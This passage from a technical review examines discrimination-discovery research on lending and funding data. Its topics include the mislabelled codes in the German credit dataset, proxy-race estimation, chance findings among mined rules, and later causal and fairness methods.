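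Minimum support matters even more here than in the German data. With a minimum support of 1%, or about eight clients, the program could infer no rule with a ratio of 1.05 or more. All the notable indirect results in this dataset therefore depend on very small groups.

### Later methods

The 2010 article compares indirect discrimination discovery with attacks on privacy, in which someone combines an anonymised dataset with outside facts to learn about individuals. It leaves open whether methods from privacy research could help. Ruggieri, Hajian and colleagues (2014), in *Anti-discrimination Analysis Using Privacy Attack Strategies*, took up the idea by casting an anti-discrimination authority as the attacker. One of their strategies uses Fréchet bounds, which give the smallest and largest possible overlap between two groups when only their sizes are known. The count of at least 75 black applicants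 with bad ratings is one such bound. Other strategies adapt "minimality attacks" and attacks that infer a hidden attribute. The 2014 paper reports that experiments showed these strategies could be effective.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, studied how much an analyst can learn from two separate datasets, one with outcomes and proxies, such as addresses, and the other with the same proxies and race. They prove that unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome, the analyst generally cannot determine the difference between two groups' approval rates, even with more records of the same kind, and can only calculate a range. They also show how to find the narrowest range that the data allow.

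Their method combines information from every neighbourhood, whereas Theorem 6.2 uses one neutral trait at a time and assumes the lowest possible rate for everyone else in the group. But even the narrowest range can be too wide to be useful. The researchers tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications that recorded applicants' self-reported race. They used county, income or both as proxies for race, and compared each racial group with the others. Every range included the true difference, but every range also included zero. The ranges were much narrower in a medical example, where the proxies were genetic factors closely related to race.

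*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. A census supplies the link between occupation and ethnicity. The program generates possible combinations of all three attributes that fit both sources and calculates the ratio of the groups' approval rates for each one. In 25,000 simulations, the resulting range always contained the true ratio. The average of each range had a mean error of −0.01, but individual errors had a spread of 0.41, which is large for a ratio where 1 means equal treatment. The experiments used only three attributes with two values each, and computation grows exponentially as analysts add more.

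US regulators have often used a single estimate instead of a range. Lenders are generally not allowed to collect applicants' race for car loans or credit cards, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Kallus and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

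*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines what happens when analysts treat such estimates as people's actual race. Errors in the estimates mix the groups, which tends to hide differences between them. Suppose a lender refuses 50% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants. If 20% of the people labelled black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are black, the labelled groups have refusal rates of 42% and 12%, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30.

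Errors in real estimates of race can also exaggerate a gap, because they vary with a neighbourhood's racial composition and economic conditions. Xin and colleagues compared estimated and self-reported race using North Carolina voter records and car insurance premiums, and found that the estimates could overstate or understate gaps. They also describe BIRDiE, a 2025 method by McCartan and colleagues that corrects the estimates by using surnames as additional evidence about race. It assumes that people who share a race, location and other recorded characteristics have the same chance of an outcome whatever their surname.

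## Do the rules it found show discrimination, and what did later research change?

Ruggieri and colleagues took most of their examples from the German credit data and treated each good or bad rating as a lender's decision to grant or refuse credit. Later documentation contradicts this: according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same 1,000 records of loans from 1973 to 1975, a rating shows whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, add that a regional bank in southern Germany had approved everyone in the data. Rules mined from the data therefore cannot show whom the bank refused.

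Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini acknowledged that their second dataset, the PKDD 1999 loan records, contains no discriminatory decision to discover because it records repayment. By that standard, the German records contain no such decision either.

### What repayment records can show

Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination by motive. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker analysed in 1957, the decision-maker dislikes a group. Becker's work suggests that this is unprofitable in a sufficiently competitive market, because an employer who turns away good black workers loses them to competitors. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker judges an individual by the average performance of their group. Ruggieri and colleagues cite field experiments showing that this can be profitable, although it is illegal.

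Suppose 20% of a bank's younger borrowers and 30% of its older ones fail to repay. If the bank refuses a reliable 60-year-old because of the 30% figure, it is practicing statistical discrimination. A rule mined from the German data could provide such a figure, but it would not show that any loan officer had used it.

Repayment records can even make discrimination against a group look like favouritism towards it. If a bank disliked lending to women and approved only the safest female applicants, those women would probably repay more reliably than the men. An analyst who read good ratings as approvals would conclude that the bank favoured women.

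The percentages do not describe the bank's ordinary clients either, because the sample's compilers heavily oversampled bad loans, giving 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. Oversampling bad loans can lower extended lift. For example, if a context had 1,000 borrowers with 50 bad loans, and a protected group of 100 of them had 10 bad loans, the rates would be 5% and 10%, and extended lift would be 2. A sample with all the bad loans and a tenth of the good ones would contain 10 bad loans out of 19 in the group and 50 out of 145 overall, so extended lift would fall to 1.53. The article's ratios may therefore understate some differences in repayment.

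### Wrong labels

In a 2019 report, Ulrike Grömping of Beuth University of Applied Sciences Berlin corrected the code table that researchers had used to interpret the data. One code, thought to mean women who were divorced, separated or married, also covers single men. Researchers therefore cannot tell a borrower's sex from the records, and the article's rules about "non-single women" describe an unknown mix of women and men.

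The same error undermines a check that Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini made with a second list of groups. From that check, they concluded that lenders favoured single men and people in their forties. But single men share a code with non-single women, so the code labelled "male single" must stand for other people. The actual single men were in the group that the researchers considered disadvantaged.

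The codes for foreign workers are reversed. Fabris and colleagues point out that with the old labels, fewer than 5% of the borrowers would appear to be German. Correcting the codes changes the article's example for Theorem 7.2, which infers one group's rate from that of the opposite group. In the original example, everyone recorded as not being a foreign worker had a good rating, compared with 80% of those recorded as foreign workers. With the corrected codes, all the foreign workers had good ratings, and the other borrowers had bad ratings at twice the average rate for the context.

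The reversal also affects the direct search. The list of protected groups included "foreign worker = yes", a code found in more than 95% of the records. Adding it to the condition of a neutral rule removes very few people, so many neutral rules must have a near copy that counts as potentially discriminatory (PD). These copies, which are actually about German borrowers, probably make up a large part of the 1.45 million PD rules the search found at a minimum support of 1%.

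Other labels in the examples also look doubtful because, if they were right, borrowers in a weak position would be among the most reliable. One of the article's contexts supposedly consists of people with low savings, no checking account, and a "critical" credit history or credit elsewhere. Only 2.7% of them had a bad rating, compared with 30% of the whole dataset. People with "no known savings" also did better than average, with 17.8% bad ratings. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the errors in the old code table as severe, so the article's descriptions of savings, accounts and credit history need checking against the corrected table.

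None of this affects the article's technical results. A program finds the same number of rules in the same time whatever the codes mean, and the theorems hold for any groups. The test that hid the protected items and compared an inferred ratio with the actual one also remains valid, because both ratios use the same codes. Fabris and colleagues make a similar point about numerical results in general, but they exclude exploratory analysis and work that explains results in terms of the attributes. That exception covers the article's examples of who fared badly and where.

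The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the original dataset, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), still listed the old labels in August 2026, and Fabris and colleagues found that researchers kept extracting sex from the shared code years after the correction. Researchers can still use the outcome correctly, as a record of repayment. For example, *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates lending policies with the German data and calculates the lender's profit from interest and losses on default. But the data still exclude the applicants whom the bank refused.

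### How much could be chance?

The corrected documentation still gives age in years, so the groups defined only by age are probably what the article says they are. But they can be tiny. In three of the article's examples, every member of the protected group had a bad rating:

| Group | Context | Bad ratings in the group | Bad ratings in the context | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 52.6 | 1–4 years in job, savings of 1,000 or more | 2 of 2 | 11% | 1 in 153 |
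| "Non-single women" over 52.6 | Used car | 3 of 3 | 16.5% | about 1 in 220 |
| Over 52.6 | 1–4 years in job, two existing credits | 5 of 5 | 27.8% | about 1 in 600 |

The article does not give these probabilities, but they follow from its figures. The 18 people in the first context form 153 possible pairs, only one of which consists of the two older people. The other two probabilities assume that each person's risk of a bad rating equaled the overall rate in their context.

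The authors picked these examples for their high ratios from the output of a search through millions of rules. The results would be surprising if they had chosen each group and context in advance. Among 1,000 unrelated contexts like the first one, luck alone would produce six or seven in which the two older people got the only two bad ratings.

Testing each rule for statistical significance reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even if groups differed from the rest of their contexts only by chance, a test at the usual 5% level could be expected to flag up to 72,500 of the 1.45 million PD rules. Because the rules overlap, false results would also come in clusters, with the same few borrowers producing many rules that look like separate findings.

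The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A rule would then pass only if its probability were below about 1 in 29 million. The rule about the two older savers could not pass, because no result for two people out of 18 can have a probability lower than 1 in 153.

In their 2009 paper on measuring discrimination, Pedreschi and colleagues calculated their measures from a table that counts people by group and outcome, and assessed statistical significance with standard methods for comparing proportions. The 2010 article cites this work and notes that courts usually expect statistical validation, especially when a rule covers very few cases, but its own examples include no such tests.

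### Real decisions about research funding

*Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2013) later studied actual decisions, on 3,790 applications to an Italian funding programme for young scientists. One part of the programme was for researchers aged up to 33 without a permanent post, and the other was for researchers aged up to 39 with one. To pass peer review, a proposal needed the highest possible score on all four criteria. Among researchers without a permanent post, 3.4% of women and 4.9% of men passed. Among those with one, 3.9% of women and 8.4% of men passed.

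The researchers adapted situation testing rather than using extended lift to find contexts. In situation testing, investigators send out pairs of applicants who match in everything relevant except, for example, sex. For each woman whose proposal failed, a program compared proposals on age, publications, costs, research area and other attributes to find the eight most similar led by women and the eight most similar led by men. If the women's rejection rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than the men's, the program labelled the case as discrimination. It labelled the cases of 26% of the rejected women without permanent posts and 38% of those with them.

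Romei and colleagues then used rule-learning programs to describe the labelled cases and selected four contexts. They tested each with logistic regression, which estimates how sex affects the odds of success while holding other recorded factors constant:

| Context | Women who passed | Men who passed | Women's odds relative to men's | Stated significance | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
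| Life sciences, at least two young researchers, few publications with many co-authors | 0 of 25 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 | 90% | 1 in 19 |
| Physical and analytical chemistry, large budget, aged up to 35 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 0.25 | 95% | 1 in 5 |
| High costs for both young and established researchers | 0 of 14 | 4 of 16 | 0.42 | Below 90% | 1 in 15 |
| Aged up to 32, requesting at least €310,000 | 1 of 70 | 16 of 131 | 0.30 | 99% | about 1 in 190 |

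The last column, calculated from the counts in the table, gives the probability that so few women would have passed if reviewers had picked the successful proposals in that context at random. Unlike the regression, it does not adjust for differences between the proposals.

The last context has by far the strongest evidence. The significance levels stated for the regressions look too high because the printed standard errors are large. For the life sciences context, the estimate is 1.17 standard errors from zero, while a 90% level normally requires about 1.64. Likelihood-based tests can give different results in small samples, but the gap is wide enough to leave the stated level in doubt.

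Testing the contexts on the same applications used to find them also makes the results look stronger. The search favoured contexts in which women had done badly, so a regression on those records was likely to show the same pattern. Applications from a later funding round would have provided a fairer test.

The study does show how investigating a mined rule can reveal a possible explanation for it. Among proposals with high costs for both young and established researchers, those from women tended to spend proportionally more on established researchers, although the programme aimed to support the hiring of young ones. Romei and colleagues suggest that reviewers might have had a legitimate reason for marking these proposals down. They also left the second stage of selection out of the search, partly because it involved interviews. The records did not show how well applicants had answered questions,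 so unrecorded differences could easily have explained the results.

### Separating discrimination from other causes

Romei and colleagues thought the 2010 method's main limitation was that it did not control for who was in each group. A group may be refused more often in a context because its members differ from other applicants in something that legitimately matters, such as skills. Statisticians call a factor that affects both group membership and the outcome a confounder, though analysts often use the word for any factor that predicts both.

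Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, try to remove the influence of such factors by weighting people. A propensity score is the probability that someone belongs to the protected group, given their other attributes. If women are the protected group, a man whose occupation and working hours are typical of women has a high score. The method gives each man the weight

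e / (1 − e),

where e is his propensity score. Men who resemble the women in the data thus count for more in the comparison.

In an example from the paper, a woman with a low income has 15 close neighbours. Four of the seven women among them have low incomes, as do three of the eight men. The unweighted gap is 57% − 37.5%, or about 20 percentage points. If the five better-paid men have a propensity score of 0.8 and the other three have 0.5, each better-paid man gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 1. The men's weighted rate of low income is then 3/23, or 13%, and the gap grows to 44 points. If the better-paid men instead had a score of zero, they would drop out of the comparison. The men's rate would be 100%, and women would appear to be favoured.

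Qureshi and colleagues applied the method to US census data on 48,842 people, treating an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. Weighting usually reduced the measured discrimination against women, so the simple comparison had often overstated it. In data on 1,994 US communities, where the outcome was the rate of violent crime, the simple comparison understated the disadvantage of communities with a black majority. Neither dataset contains decisions, so these results show how much an adjustment can change a measurement but do not identify anyone who discriminated.

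Choosing which attributes to compare people on is difficult. If employers keep women out of well-paid occupations, a comparison of women and men in the same occupation misses that part of the discrimination. If the analyst ignores occupation, the comparison may include differences that have other causes. Causal networks help make such choices explicit. They use arrows to show which attributes influence which others, so an analyst can see whether a path leads from sex to income directly or through occupation. In 2015 Francesco Bonchi, Sara Hajian and colleagues proposed a method that, according to Qureshi and colleagues, learns such a network from data and searches it for patterns of discrimination or favouritism. But an analyst often cannot tell from data alone which way an arrow should point.

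Álvarez and Ruggieri have combined causal models with situation testing in a method called counterfactual situation testing, which they extended in 2025 to people with several protected attributes. The method uses a causal model to estimate what a complainant's other attributes would have been if she had belonged to a different group. It then compares the outcomes of people who resemble her with those of people who resemble this altered version of her. For Clara, the mother with 12 papers in their earlier example, the second set might contain men with more than 12 papers. The result depends on whether the causal model correctly describes how motherhood affects publication.

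### Prevention and influence

Researchers have since tried to prevent discrimination in the training data, the learning algorithm and the finished classifier, the three stages anticipated in the 2010 article. Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer built on the Pisa group's definitions with a method that alters training records until the extended lift of each discriminatory rule falls below α.

In the New York example, which uses invented counts, 150 of the 200 black applicants had bad ratings and extended lift was 3. To bring it below 2, a program could change 63 of those 150 ratings to good. The black applicants' rate of bad ratings would fall to 43.5% and the city's to 21.85%, a ratio of 1.99. If the ratings were biased decisions, this might correct some of them. If they recorded repayment, as in the German data, the change would put 63 false records of repaid loans into the classifier's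 training data.

One way to change the learning algorithm is to penalise predictions that depend on the protected attribute, a method Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2012. Another approach is to set a different approval threshold for each group after training. Gupta and colleagues used the German data to study how much profit a lender would lose with such thresholds. Policies that raised the benefit of the worst-off group could preserve about 98% of the lender's maximum profit, but completely equalising the groups' benefits reduced profit to below 75% of the maximum.

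The German data became a standard test for research on algorithmic fairness. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on the subject published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found that 35 used the data, making it the third most popular dataset. They suggest that its use in early work, including the Pisa group's 2008 paper, helped to establish it. They advise readers to treat any experiment that extracts sex from these data as "noisy at best".

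In May 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 100 citations of the 2010 article and 381 of the shorter 2008 paper it extends.
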